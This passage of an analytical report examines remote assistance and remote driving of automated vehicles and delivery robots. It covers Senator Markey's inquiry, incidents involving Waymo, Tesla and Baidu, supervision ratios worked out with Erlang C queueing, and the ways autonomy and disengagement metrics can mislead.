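Companies can fit a vehicle with several modems that use different networks, which helps. But Brettin and colleagues point out that the company controls neither the cell towers nor the number of other people using them. They consider it almost impossible to guarantee a connection reliable enough for a safety argument.

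A lost connection should be harmless while the ADS is driving inside its ODD, since the van can carry on or pull over by itself. But a remote driver takes the van through the road works because the ADS is not designed for the site. If the link drops halfway through, only the ADS could steer the van to a safe stop, and it would have to do so in conditions it cannot handle. Brettin and colleagues call this an undefined state. The van might hit a worker, or it might brake as hard as it can and be hit by the car behind.

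Braking gently in a straight line, the obvious response to a lost connection, may be unsafe. Several of the same researchers had earlier simulated a remotely driven vehicle losing its connection on an urban road with another vehicle behind it, varying how hard the first vehicle braked and how quickly the second driver reacted. A rear-end collision was likely even when the braking was no harder than a human driver's. The British Standards Institution also warns in its guide to remote operation that a straight-line stop is unlikely to be low-risk in many situations, and it calls for enough self-driving ability on board to carry out a safer maneuver. Lane-keeping software of the kind sold in ordinary cars would not be enough, because it relies on a human supervisor, who can no longer intervene once the connection is lost.

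Other engineers have proposed that remote drivers always keep enough clear road ahead to brake to a stop, or that route planners avoid streets with poor network coverage and lower the speed where the signal weakens. Both ideas are useful, but a clear road ahead doesn't prevent the car behind from hitting the vehicle when it brakes, and coverage can worsen after it is measured.

Brettin and colleagues would instead give remote operation its own ODD, limited to situations where the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition without any connection, using an onboard system that may be separate from the ADS. In their example, the ADS can drive on highways at up to 80 km/h (50 mph) in dry weather but not in rain. A remote driver may take over when it rains, because the emergency system can still stop the vehicle safely on a wet road. Neither the ADS nor the emergency system can handle snow, so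 an authority might permit the service in summer but not in winter.

The condition removes much of the appeal of remote driving. Companies often present remote drivers as a way to operate in places where Level 4 software is not good enough. Under this proposal, the company would need software that can stop the vehicle safely in those places without human help, which Brettin and colleagues acknowledge amounts to a Level 4 system. Stopping is easier than completing a trip, so the company would still save some work, but it could no longer claim that a remote driver can take the van anywhere.

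The argument seems sound, but its practical effects are unclear because the paper is conceptual and its proposed emergency system has not been trialed. The effects would also depend heavily on speed. At 10 mph a van can stop in about 2 meters, and the traffic behind it is probably moving slowly too, so simply stopping will often be good enough. A truck stopping in a highway lane is far more dangerous, so companies can drive slow delivery vehicles remotely in many more places than trucks, though not across railroad tracks.

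### Senator Markey's inquiry

Most of what the public knows about remote operation at American companies comes from one inquiry. On February 3, 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 14 questions to each of seven companies. Aurora develops self-driving trucks, and Nuro is known for delivery vehicles. The other five, May Mobility, Motional, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox, carry passengers. He asked how often remote staff step in, where they work, what qualifications they have, how much latency there is and how the companies protect the connection from attackers. His staff sent follow-up questions, and the latest reply they cite is from March 29.

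All seven companies refused to say how often their vehicles receive human help, which was the most important of the 14 questions. Without the answer, nobody outside the companies can tell a vehicle that needs help once a month from one that needs it on every street.

A raw count of assistance requests can mislead. Cautious software might request confirmation many times a day in situations it would have handled correctly, and a rival's overconfident software would look better because it asked less often. But a company could publish its count and explain it. The count matters for safety as well as marketing because even careful assistants make mistakes. If one answer in 1,000 is wrong, a fleet that makes 100 requests a day receives a wrong answer every ten days on average, and a fleet that makes 10,000 receives ten a day.

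The companies were more forthcoming about latency, though only somewhat:

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, US staff | 150 ms | None published |
| Waymo, overseas staff | 250 ms | None published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | None published |
| Motional | 300 ms to the person, 80 ms back | None published |
| Zoox | None published | 333 ms |
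| Aurora | Not provided | Not provided |
| Tesla | Not provided | Not provided |

Each company has in effect chosen its own latency limit, and the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey treats the resulting spread as a serious risk. The figures are weaker evidence of risk than its report suggests, because nearly all of the companies say that their staff advise the vehicle and do not drive it. The 300-millisecond warning about remote driving therefore does not apply to them directly. It does apply to Tesla, which told the senator that its remote staff can drive a car at up to 10 mph and is one of the two companies that gave no latency figure.

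Several companies added that their vehicles pull over if they cannot reach an assistant in time. Markey's staff present this as a concession that the vehicles depend on people. That inference is weak, because a Level 4 vehicle is supposed to stop without help. They make a better point when they say the companies assume that the vehicle can always pull over unaided. Brettin and colleagues question the same assumption in the construction site case.

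### Overseas staff, licenses and training

Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants abroad, who make up half of its remote-assistance workforce. It told a Senate hearing in February 2026 that some of them work in the Philippines. Waymo requires its overseas assistants to hold a local driver's license, but not a US one. Motional's only assistants without a US license are a few people who cannot get one because of a physical disability.

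Markey's office objects to overseas assistance because the connection is slower, foreign data-protection and security laws may apply, and the staff have not passed an American driving exam. The first objection is the least convincing, because the overseas connection adds a tenth of a second in each direction, while a person may need several seconds to answer. Still, Waymo's latency is two-thirds higher overseas, which undercuts its argument that distance matters less than network quality.

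Knowledge of traffic law matters more. An assistant who has never driven in the United States may not know whether a car must stop for a school bus on the other side of the road. An American license is only a rough test of that knowledge, because school-bus rules differ between states, and a driver who passed the exam in Michigan years ago may never have learned the Texas version. A test on the law of the city where the vehicles run would be a better measure.

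Waymo says it reviews its assistants' driving histories and criminal records, tests them for drugs, and checks their color vision and spatial recognition. This screening should exclude plainly unsuitable people, but it does not measure how often those who pass give wrong answers. The company could measure that by sending them recorded requests with known answers.

Remote driving also requires physical skill. Some years ago the Estonian company Cleveron, which was developing a delivery vehicle with a top speed of 31 mph (50 km/h), worked with a driving school to design an exam for its remote drivers. According to FreightWaves' *Can you pass a driving test for remote vehicle operation?*, candidates took special training, after which they had to complete six field exercises within 15 minutes and then drive in city traffic to the standard of the Estonian driving test. The first four candidates,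 all Cleveron employees, passed without errors and needed about five minutes for the exercises.

A good driver can evidently learn to steer a small vehicle through a screen, but an ordinary driving exam, even when taken remotely, leaves out much of what makes the job difficult. A candidate who has been driving for ten minutes knows what is around the vehicle, whereas a remote driver on duty may connect to a van already wedged between a skip and a lamppost without having seen how it got there. An exam for that job should start candidates in the middle of an awkward scene, vary the delay while they drive and cut the connection without notice. AVSC's voluntary guidance of August 2026 covers training for remote assistants, who do not steer.

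### The reply that vehicles can reject bad advice

All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. Zoox wrote that its robotaxi "would not act upon any resulting guidance that conflicts with reality". Waymo made the more modest claim that its system can reject a suggestion.

The school-bus incident in Austin on January 12, 2026, is a good test of this claim. According to the NTSB, the bus had stopped shortly before 8 am to pick up pupils on East Oltorf Street, an undivided road with two through-lanes in each direction. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus on its own side of the road. The Waymo car sent a query to a remote assistant about whether this was a school bus with active signals, and a fourth car drove by in the lane next to it. The assistant then answered "No", and the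 Waymo car set off while the bus's stop arms were still out. The driver behind followed, and nobody was hurt.

In Austin, the car's software did not reject the assistant's answer, possibly because it had no independent way to check it. Software can reject a path drawn through a wall because the lidar detects the wall. But here the software had requested help because it could not reliably determine whether the bus was loading children. To reject the answer, it would have needed separate evidence that children were boarding, and with that evidence it might not have requested help.

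The companies' reply is therefore much more plausible for some mistakes than for others. A vehicle can catch advice that conflicts with what its sensors measure, such as a path through a parked car. It is poorly equipped to catch a wrong answer about what a sign, signal or gesture means, which is where it most needs human help. In Austin, the human made things worse, because the car had correctly stopped and would have stayed stopped for longer if nobody had answered.

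Markey's office has asked about two explanations that look unlikely: that the assistant lacked a US license, or saw outdated pictures because of a slow connection. The NTSB says the assistant was in Novi, Michigan. Waymo's typical latency for US staff is 150 milliseconds, and the bus was standing still with its lights flashing on a clear morning. The assistant may have misread the picture, misunderstood the question or pressed the wrong button. The assistant may also have seen cars driving past and assumed there was no reason to stop. Investigators have not yet determined a probable cause or said what the assistant's screen showed.

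The school district had already reported several Waymo cars passing stopped buses since the start of the school year, and Waymo had notified regulators of a recall in December 2025 to update the software in 3,067 vehicles. A sensible precaution would be for the software to treat the assistant's two possible answers differently, because a wrong "No" may put a car among children, while a wrong "Yes, it is a school bus" only makes the car wait a minute. The software could require two assistants to agree before it accepts a "No", or keep the car still for as long as it detects anything that resembles a stop arm.

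### Tesla's crashes under remote driving

When a remote driver makes a mistake, no ADS stands between the mistake and the vehicle's wheels. Tesla's reports to NHTSA describe five crashes of this kind:

| Date and place | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025, Austin | The remote driver turned left, mounted a curb and hit a metal fence | 8 mph |
| January 2026, Austin | The remote driver went straight ahead into a temporary barricade at a construction site | 9 mph |
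| May 2026, Houston | The car left a dead-end road, entered a grassy slope and hit a hidden tree stump | 2 mph |
| August 2026, Dallas | The car hit a parked SUV while passing between it and a concrete mixer | 0.4 mph |
| August 2026, Austin | The car hit a dumpster while passing between it and a utility pole | 1 mph |

The public learned of the first two crashes only in May 2026, when Tesla stopped redacting its crash descriptions, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). In both cases, a safety monitor in the car had asked for help. In the first, the ADS would not move forward. In the second, the monitor wanted help with navigation, and the remote driver took over while the car was stopped, according to NHTSA's *Report 13781-14043* (2026). The details of the two August crashes come from UA.News' *Five Tesla crashes recorded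 in the US during remote control*.

The total was still five in late November 2026. In *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, Motorhead (2026) counted five remote-driving crashes among the 43 robotaxi crash reports that Tesla had filed since July 2025; the data ran up to September. This is one financial analyst's reading of the reports, but the first five descriptions match it. Motorhead found no remote driver at the controls in any of the more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and Zoox since 2021.

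The damage was minor in most cases. According to Particle.news' *Unredacted NHTSA Reports Show Tesla Robotaxi Crashes Under Remote Control*, the safety monitor reported minor injuries after the car hit the fence. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* notes that no passengers were on board in either of the first two crashes. There were also none on board in the later three.

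The crash reports can't show how often remote driving leads to a collision, because they cover only crashes. For the same reason, Electrek's observation in July that every remote intervention in the reports had ended in a collision is not evidence about the safety of remote driving. Measuring that would require the number of crashes per remote-driving session, and Tesla does not publish how many sessions there are. Five crashes in 50 sessions would be a terrible record, while five in 50,000 might be acceptable for cars that were already stuck. Remote driving accounts for more than a tenth of the reports and presumably a much smaller share of the distance, which suggests a higher crash rate per mile, but remote drivers also handle the hardest parts of the trip.

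Latency is unlikely to have been the main cause of the three slowest crashes. In 300 milliseconds, a car moves about 27 centimeters at 2 mph and about 5 centimeters at 0.4 mph. A person who knew the stump or the SUV was there could have stopped in time despite the delay. The remote drivers seem to have lacked a good sense of the space around the car. A driver on board can lean out of the window, look back along the side of the car or get out and walk around it. A remote driver has only the camera views, which don't show a stump hidden in the grass. For a delivery company whose vans squeeze past dumpsters every day, this limited sense of the surroundings may be a bigger problem than latency.

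The reports are also unclear about who was driving. NHTSA's *Report 13781-15395* (2026), on the Houston crash, includes Tesla's description of an ADS "being supported remotely" and a "remote assistance operator" who continued to recover the car and hit the stump. Those words suggest assistance, but Tesla entered a remote operator in the driver field, and the description makes little sense unless that person was steering. Motorhead found that Tesla had listed the ADS as "verified engaged" in all five reports and had not marked a remote operator in two of them. The ADS entry may still be correct, because the federal reporting order covers crashes within 30 seconds of the system's use. But anyone who counted crashes from that entry alone would blame the software for five collisions that people caused.

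Waymo has kept a narrower option for stuck cars. In a letter to Markey quoted by Electrek, it said that specially trained staff in the United States can prompt a car to creep forward at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, to clear a traffic lane, but that it had never used this outside training. These limits would have prevented the crashes at 8 and 9 mph, though not necessarily the one with the stump.

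### After a collision

Remote staff can do little about a collision that is a second away, but they have much to do afterward. At about 8:30 am on January 23, 2026, a 9-year-old girl got out of a car near her school in Santa Monica, California, and hurried across the road between two stationary vehicles. An unoccupied Waymo car approaching at 17 mph braked but hit her, then stopped almost immediately (NTSB, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian*, 2026). She fell, then walked to the curb with minor injuries.

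No remote assistant could have acted in time to prevent this. The assistant, again working from Novi, called 911 and later gave the car directions to move to the curb, where it stayed until the police came.

The order of those actions was sensible. The car had stopped in a traffic lane, so somebody had to move it, but only once the girl was clear of it, as the Cruise case in San Francisco had shown. She walked away before the car moved. If she had still been on the ground, the assistant would have had to use the cameras to check whether she was clear, or leave the car in the lane until someone on the street could look.

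Waymo reserves such work for an Event Response Team, based entirely in the United States and certified to deal with emergency services and the aftermath of collisions. The preliminary account does not show whether the assistant in Santa Monica belonged to that team or how many seconds passed before the call. Still, the assistant called for help, whereas Starship's staff in Tallinn considered the matter closed without knowing that bus passengers had been hurt. Waymo's assistant had an easier case, since the girl was in front of the car and its sensors had registered the impact. To manage crashes as well as Waymo managed this one, a company has to require its remote staff to call for help before they know whether anyone is hurt.

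## How many vehicles one person can oversee

A delivery company that replaces the driver in each van with a remote supervisor saves labor only if each supervisor covers more than one van. With two vans per supervisor, driving labor falls by half, and with ten it falls by 90%. Going from ten to a hundred saves only another nine percentage points, and by then the people who load the vans and rescue stuck ones probably cost more than the supervisors.

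The supervision ratio is the number of vehicles in service per supervisor on duty, not per supervisor employed. Aurora's remote assistants work 12-hour shifts, three or four days a week, according to Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. They average 42 hours a week, so staffing one desk for all 168 hours takes four employees, before allowing for holidays and sickness. A company with 20 vehicles per supervisor on duty may therefore employ one supervisor for every five vehicles. Drivers work in shifts too, so the saving is the same, but comparing one company's supervisors on duty with another's supervisors employed would be badly misleading.

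### Watching, driving and answering

The number of vehicles one person can oversee depends on how much of that person's time each vehicle takes. If a supervisor has a second or two to react when a vehicle misses a pedestrian, they have to watch that vehicle continuously, so the ratio is one to one, as at Tallinn Airport. A supervisor with eight video feeds would look at each vehicle for about an eighth of the time and miss most errors that develop that fast.

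Remote driving also takes a person's full attention, but only while they are driving. If each robot needs a remote driver for a quarter of its trip, one driver can serve at most four robots, and only if no two need driving at the same time. Germany's rule allows this because it limits a remote driver to one vehicle at a time.

Helping vehicles only on request takes the least staff time. Tesla's remote staff watch a queue of requests and connect to a car only when the software assigns it to them, according to the company's letter to Markey. Waymo's assistants return to a general pool after each answer. One person can serve dozens of vehicles this way because most of them need no human attention at any moment. However, nobody is watching for errors that don't trigger a request, so a high ratio of vehicles to staff is evidence that supervision takes little staff time per vehicle, not that it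 is close.

### Workload and waiting

For help on request, the workload is simple to calculate:

a = r·m/60

where a is the average number of people kept busy, r is the number of requests per hour from the whole fleet, and m is the number of minutes each request takes, including the time the person needs to understand the scene.

Suppose a company runs 30 grocery vans, each van sends one request an hour, and each request takes a supervisor three minutes. The requests then need a = 30 × 3/60 = 1.5 hours of supervisor time every hour. One supervisor can't keep up, and two would be busy 75% of the time on average.

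Two supervisors could not cover 40 vans, even though the average workload is exactly enough for two people (40 × 3/60 = 2), because requests arrive irregularly. The supervisors would sometimes be idle and at other times have several vans waiting, and they could never make up for the idle minutes.

The Danish mathematician Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the size of such queues for telephone exchanges in the early 20th century. His formula, now known as Erlang C, gives the probability P that a request has to wait when c people are on duty:

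P = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + X)

X = (a^c / c!) · c/(c − a)

The average wait, in minutes, is then

W = P·m/(c − a)

The term c − a is the spare capacity. As it shrinks toward zero, the wait grows without limit. With two supervisors on duty, the grocery company gets these results:

| Vans | Share of time each supervisor is busy | Requests that have to wait | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
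| 10 | 25% | 10% | 12 seconds |
| 20 | 50% | 33% | 1 minute |
| 30 | 75% | 64% | 3.9 minutes |
| 36 | 90% | 85% | 12.8 minutes |

Adding six vans to the 30-van fleet more than triples the wait, although the supervisors are still idle for a tenth of their time. A manager who sees that idle time as waste will be tempted to add vans when doing so would make the wait much longer.

Erlang C overestimates the wait in a small fleet because a van already waiting for help cannot send another request, and the formula does not account for this. The correction reduces the average wait for 36 vans to just under four minutes. But the queue is shorter only because three or four of the vans are out of action at any moment, which delays their deliveries.

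Waits are shorter in large fleets. Twenty supervisors covering 300 vans also have 15 vans each and are busy 75% of the time, but the average wait is only about six seconds because one of them is nearly always free. A small trial therefore needs more supervisors per vehicle than a large service with identical software, and its ratio is a poor guide to what the company could achieve at scale.

### Waymo's 70 agents

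On February 17, 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time. It had a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, which drove over four million miles (about 6.4 million km) a week. From these figures:

3,000 / 70 ≈ 43 vehicles per agent

4,000,000 / (70 × 168) ≈ 340 miles per agent-hour

The ratio of 43 is somewhat too high, because the 3,000 vehicles include those that were charging or under repair. The mileage gives a better estimate because it counts only driving.

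If an answer takes 30 seconds and the agents are never idle, each agent can give 120 answers an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles that the cars drive. This is an upper limit, and the agents may help less often. The 30 seconds is an assumption; Waymo told Markey only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. At ten seconds, the limit would be one answer every 0.9 miles, and at two minutes, one every 11 miles.

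Agents must answer requests at well below the ceiling rate, because the queue would grow endlessly if they were never idle. Some of the 70 agents also belong to the Event Response Team, so they aren't always available. Requests may be much more common than answers, though. Waymo wrote in its letter to Markey that its cars resolve the "vast majority" of their requests before an agent responds.

Waymo's staffing figures show that its cars aren't secretly remote-controlled, since nobody can steer 43 cars at once, but they don't rule out frequent advice. A car that averaged 15 mph could get an answer every 11 minutes without exceeding the ceiling. The figures therefore don't prove, as a commentator claims in Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents* (2026), that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human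 input.

Better software should raise the ratio over time. Waymo told Markey that it had "materially reduced" its requests per mile, but gave no rate. Motional wrote in its own letter that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. The drop suggests real progress with obstacles, but because these figures are shares, they do not show whether the total number of interactions fell.

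### Cruise's figures, and those for delivery robots

In November 2023, shortly after it stopped driverless service, Cruise told CNBC that it had kept roughly one remote assistant on duty for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, wrote that the cars had remote assistance 2–4% of the time. Helping 15 cars 2% of the time would take 30% of one assistant's time, and helping 20 cars 4% of the time would take 80%, so Cruise's assistants had spare time on average, but perhaps not much at the upper end.

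The New York Times reported that month that Cruise's staff had intervened every 2.5 to five miles and that the company had 1.5 operations workers per car. The second figure, which critics seized on, counts all operations employees, not just the remote assistants on duty at one time. Even if each assistant's desk took four employees to staff, one assistant per 15 to 20 cars would come to less than 0.3 employees per car, so most of the workers must have been doing other jobs, such as cleaning, charging and recovering cars.

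Waymo's maximum of one answer every 2.8 miles is within the range the newspaper gave for Cruise. Waymo's cars may well need much less help than Cruise's did, but its staffing figures aren't enough to prove it.

For delivery robots, companies' targets are easier to find than information about their actual practice. *DoorDash and Coco deploy robot fleet with remote operators for urban delivery* (Buntz, 2025) describes Starship as aiming for more than 99% autonomy, with remote assistance as a fallback. If the remaining 1% is a share of driving time, one person could serve at most 100 robots, or about 50 if they are to be busy only half the time. If it is a share of distance, one person could serve fewer, because a robot is usually standing still and covers very little distance while someone helps it. Starship's statement after the Tallinn collision that nobody monitors each robot at every moment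 describes actual practice, but doesn't give the number of robots per person.

Serve's target of Level 4 autonomy within defined zones does not determine how many robots one person can oversee, because a Level 4 robot may still need help 20 times a day to get moving again.

In April 2025, Coco's remote pilots took control at busy intersections, construction zones and awkward drop-off points, while the robot's own computer handled basic navigation. A trip is typically less than a mile, which takes up to about 12 minutes at 5 mph. As a hypothetical example, if a pilot drives for three minutes of a 12-minute trip, one pilot can serve at most four robots. Cutting the pilot's share to one minute would raise the limit to 12, so a company that relies on remote driving has much to gain from automating its street crossings.

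Regulators can also set the ratio. According to Human Progress, Chinese rules long required about one remote operator for every three robotaxis because of worries about safety and taxi drivers' jobs, though the requirement has since loosened. This legal minimum does not measure how much help the cars needed. It also applied to robotaxis, so it can't be used to work out how many driverless vans a Chinese delivery operator such as Neolix assigns to one person.

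### How busy a person can be

An older experiment suggests that people's performance drops before they are fully occupied. In 2007 Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain published a study of 42 US Navy personnel who each controlled eight, 12 or 16 highly automated missiles in a simulator. The participants redirected the missiles to new targets while handling other tasks. Those with 16 missiles performed significantly worse and were significantly less aware of the situation. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops markedly once a person is busy for more than about 70% of the time.

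The percentage, not the number of missiles, is the part of the result that matters for delivery vehicles. In the grocery example, supervisors at 75% are already past that point. They would then be tired when queues are long, and if they hurry to clear a queue, they may well give more wrong answers.

Still, unlike a delivery vehicle, a missile in flight doesn't stop and wait for an answer, and its operator has no pedestrians to look out for. The participants also kept the same missiles in view throughout, whereas a remote assistant often connects to a vehicle they have never seen before, which makes a large fleet easier to handle but each request harder to understand. The experiment supports leaving supervisors a good deal of idle time, but it can't show whether one person should oversee 15 vans or 50.

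### When every vehicle asks at once

Erlang C assumes that vehicles need help independently of one another, but a storm, a power cut or a software fault can make them all need help at the same time. If all 30 grocery vans send a request at once, the two supervisors need 45 minutes to answer them, and the average van waits 21 minutes for a supervisor. The same supervisors would usually get to a request within four minutes.

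On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected about a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote assistant to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a "concentrated spike" in requests created a backlog.

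Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a more detailed account. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal, and some cars sat at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. After over 96% of those stops, the car drove on by itself. The total includes stops caused by ordinary traffic, so it overstates how often cars were waiting for an assistant.

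The average demand was probably modest. Even if all 7,000 crossings had prompted a request and each answer had taken 30 seconds, the total would have been 58 hours of work, enough for about five people from noon to 11 pm. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty two months later. So the requests must have come very close together or taken much longer than usual to answer. Both are plausible on a dark evening with heavy traffic. Stanford CIS adds that some robotaxis were blocking others, so an assistant who dealt with each car separately might have been unable to free any of them.

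San Francisco's emergency services also had trouble reaching the company. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that 911 dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for first responders between about 3 and 8 pm. They spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold, and one call lasted 53 minutes. A stationary Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. In a summary of a later hearing, SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, notes that Waymo blamed the surge in requests for both the slow hotline and the slow answers to its cars. A company that expects the fire service to phone when a car is in the way needs separate staff to answer those calls.

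SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving autonomous vehicles between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It cautions that its records are a poor measure of the vehicles' effect because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. The largest number of incidents came between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. A suspension stops new trips, but cars already on the road still have to park or return to their depots through the same dark intersections.

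Philip Koopman, a specialist in autonomous-vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. The distinction is fair but easy to overstate, because Waymo had designed the software to request confirmation, a policy it set when its fleet was much smaller. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden increases in these requests and a way to mark an area as blacked out so that the cars send fewer of them.

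Fewer requests mean shorter queues, but also fewer human checks at dark intersections. Zoox told Markey in its letter that when its remote assistants are too busy, it instead reduces the number of available robotaxis or brings in more staff. This keeps the checks, but it works only if the company acts before a queue forms. Cummings, who now directs a robotics center at George Mason University, wants federal rules that require backup remote operations for catastrophic failures, according to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026). Backup staff would be expensive because they would be idle on most days, which is presumably why she thinks companies need a rule.

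Adding remote staff would not help if the network also failed. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) points out that the San Francisco power cut also knocked out cellular networks. A similar event could increase the demand for help while cutting vehicles off from the people who provide it.

A lost connection may have caused the largest stoppage of 2026. On the evening of March 31, more than 100 of Baidu's robotaxis stopped in Wuhan, China. Police blamed a "system malfunction" and reported no injuries, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China’s Wuhan* (2026). Some cars stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road with traffic passing on both sides. One passenger read on a screen that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came.

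For *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours and who could not reach customer service. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, told Wang that the cause was more likely a communication failure between the cars and Baidu's central system than the driving software. A commentary on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) states as fact that communication failed, and adds that the lost connection made the cars stop in place. Baidu had not published a cause when Wang wrote.

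If Zhu is right, Baidu's cars would have stopped even with one remote assistant for every car. Each passenger needed a car that could pull over by itself, or a person who could drive out to it. Field crews also have a supervision ratio, but it is much harder to raise, because a crew that spends 30 minutes on each car can clear only two an hour. Waymo reached this limit on July 4, 2026, when dozens of its cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco. Some ran out of battery and needed towing, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic* (2026).

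San Vicente (2026) reports in *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* that China suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months after the Wuhan stoppage and had resumed them by late July. According to ifeng, a draft mandatory national standard completed in June would require the onboard system to respond safely by itself when the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

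## What trial data and crash records show, and what they leave out

A supervision ratio measures how much staff time a fleet needs, not how safely it drives. Outsiders rely mostly on five published measures to judge safety, and a company can improve all five without making its vehicles safer.

| Measure | Formula | How it can improve without safer driving |
|---|---|---|
| Miles per disengagement | Miles driven by the ADS ÷ disengagements | Test on easier streets, or tell safety drivers to wait longer |
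| Interventions per trip | Interventions ÷ trips | Split long trips into short ones, or stop counting remote advice |
| Autonomy rate | Distance, time or trips without human control ÷ total | Choose the most flattering unit |
| Completed deliveries | A plain count, or completed ÷ attempted | Have people drive the hard parts |
| Crashes per million miles | Crashes ÷ miles × 1,000,000 | Count fewer small crashes, or add miles on quiet roads |

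Suppose the grocery company's software disengages once every 1,000 miles on wide suburban roads and once every 100 miles downtown. If the vans drive 5,000 miles in each area, they have 55 disengagements, or one every 182 miles. If they drive 9,000 miles in the suburbs and 1,000 downtown, they have 19, or one every 526 miles. The published figure nearly triples, though the software is the same. The figure will also fall when a company moves to harder streets, even if its software is ready for them.

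The number of disengagements also depends on when the company tells safety drivers to take over. Drivers who take over at the first doubt produce many disengagements and few crashes. If the company tells them to wait, the trial becomes more dangerous even though the number of disengagements falls, because each remaining one is riskier.

Interventions per trip is a broader measure because it can include remote advice and visits from a field crew. It depends on how a company defines a trip. If vans make 600 three-stop trips with 60 interventions, the rate is 0.1 per trip, but counting each stop as a separate trip lowers it to about 0.03. The measure also counts labeling a shadow the same as stopping the van in front of a child. It would still be useful for checking claims about staffing, but all seven companies that Senator Markey asked refused to disclose how often people step in.

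Completed deliveries are easy to count but a poor measure of safety, because a delivery counts as completed whether the software drove all the way or a remote driver steered the robot across every road. After the bus-shelter crash in Chicago, Serve told CBS News that its robots had completed hundreds of thousands of deliveries since 2025 "without a single serious incident". Serve decides which incidents count as serious, and it apparently did not count the case of a man who said he needed stitches after tripping over one of its robots. Coco's claim that none of its robots had hit "a structure like this" in over a million miles does not cover collisions with anything else.

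A valid crash rate requires crashes and miles from the same driving. The California DMV had received 915 autonomous-vehicle collision reports by January 9, 2026 (California DMV, 2026), and the state's latest annual total of test miles is about nine million. Dividing the miles by the reports gives roughly one crash every 10,000 miles, but that figure is meaningless because the reports accumulated over many years and the mileage covers only one. Even a correct rate would combine crashes that the vehicle caused with those in which another driver hit it.

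### The Tallinn Airport shuttles

The autonomy rate changes more with its definition than any other measure. Auve Tech, which made the shuttle that scratched a parked car in Helsinki, also runs its MiCa shuttles at Tallinn Airport, where they carry maintenance staff, tools and equipment between hangars. Regulators allowed it to remove the onboard operators in August 2026. AviationPros reports that the shuttles cover about 1,000 km a week with an average autonomy rate of 99.9%, and that each has its own remote supervisor. The rate is Auve Tech's own figure, and AviationPros does not define it.

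If the rate is a share of distance, the part that is not autonomous is

1,000 km × (1 − 0.999) = 1 km a week

An autonomy rate of 99.9% by distance means that a person drives the vehicle for one kilometer in every 1,000. The person could take over once per 1,000 km to drive the full kilometer around a closed section of road, or once every 10 km to move the vehicle ten meters around parked equipment. The autonomy rate is the same in both cases.

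If the rate is a share of time, the minutes of human control depend on the shuttles' speed. tportal's *EU koči vlastitu inovaciju* gives the MiCa's top speed as 25 km/h, so the week's 1,000 km would take at least 40 hours, and 0.1% of that is 2.4 minutes. With stops, the average speed might be 15 km/h, in which case the driving would take 4,000 minutes and people would be in control for four of them. If the rate is a share of trips and the average trip is 2 km, the shuttles make 500 trips a week, and 0.1% is one trip every two weeks.

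The choice of unit can greatly affect the result for a single week. Suppose supervisors take over once on each of ten trips. Each takeover lasts three minutes, but the supervisor spends most of that time looking around, and the shuttle moves only ten meters.

| Unit | Under human control | Autonomy rate |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | 100 meters of 1,000 km | 99.99% |
| Time | 30 of 4,000 minutes | 99.25% |
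| Trips | 10 of 500 | 98% |

The human share is 200 times larger when measured by trip than by distance. Measuring by distance makes any vehicle that stops when it needs help look more autonomous, because a stationary vehicle adds no distance to the human total.

Under all three definitions, the autonomy rate measures who has control and leaves out whether the supervisor is paying attention. The shuttles can drive themselves for 99.9% of the week while supervisors watch them the whole time. If a supervisor stops a shuttle a meter short of a mechanic and then lets it continue by itself, the rate may barely change. Auve Tech wants one supervisor to oversee several shuttles. To judge whether that would be safe, a regulator would need to know how many times supervisors stepped in and how quickly they had to act.

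### California's disengagement reports

California has the longest public record of human takeovers. From 2014, it required companies with testing permits to report each year how far their vehicles drove and how often the ADS disengaged because of a failure or a safety concern. The last reports cover December 2024 to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026).

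The latest figures for a delivery developer are Nuro's. Consumer Watchdog's *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go* compares them with those of two robotaxi companies:

| Company and year | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
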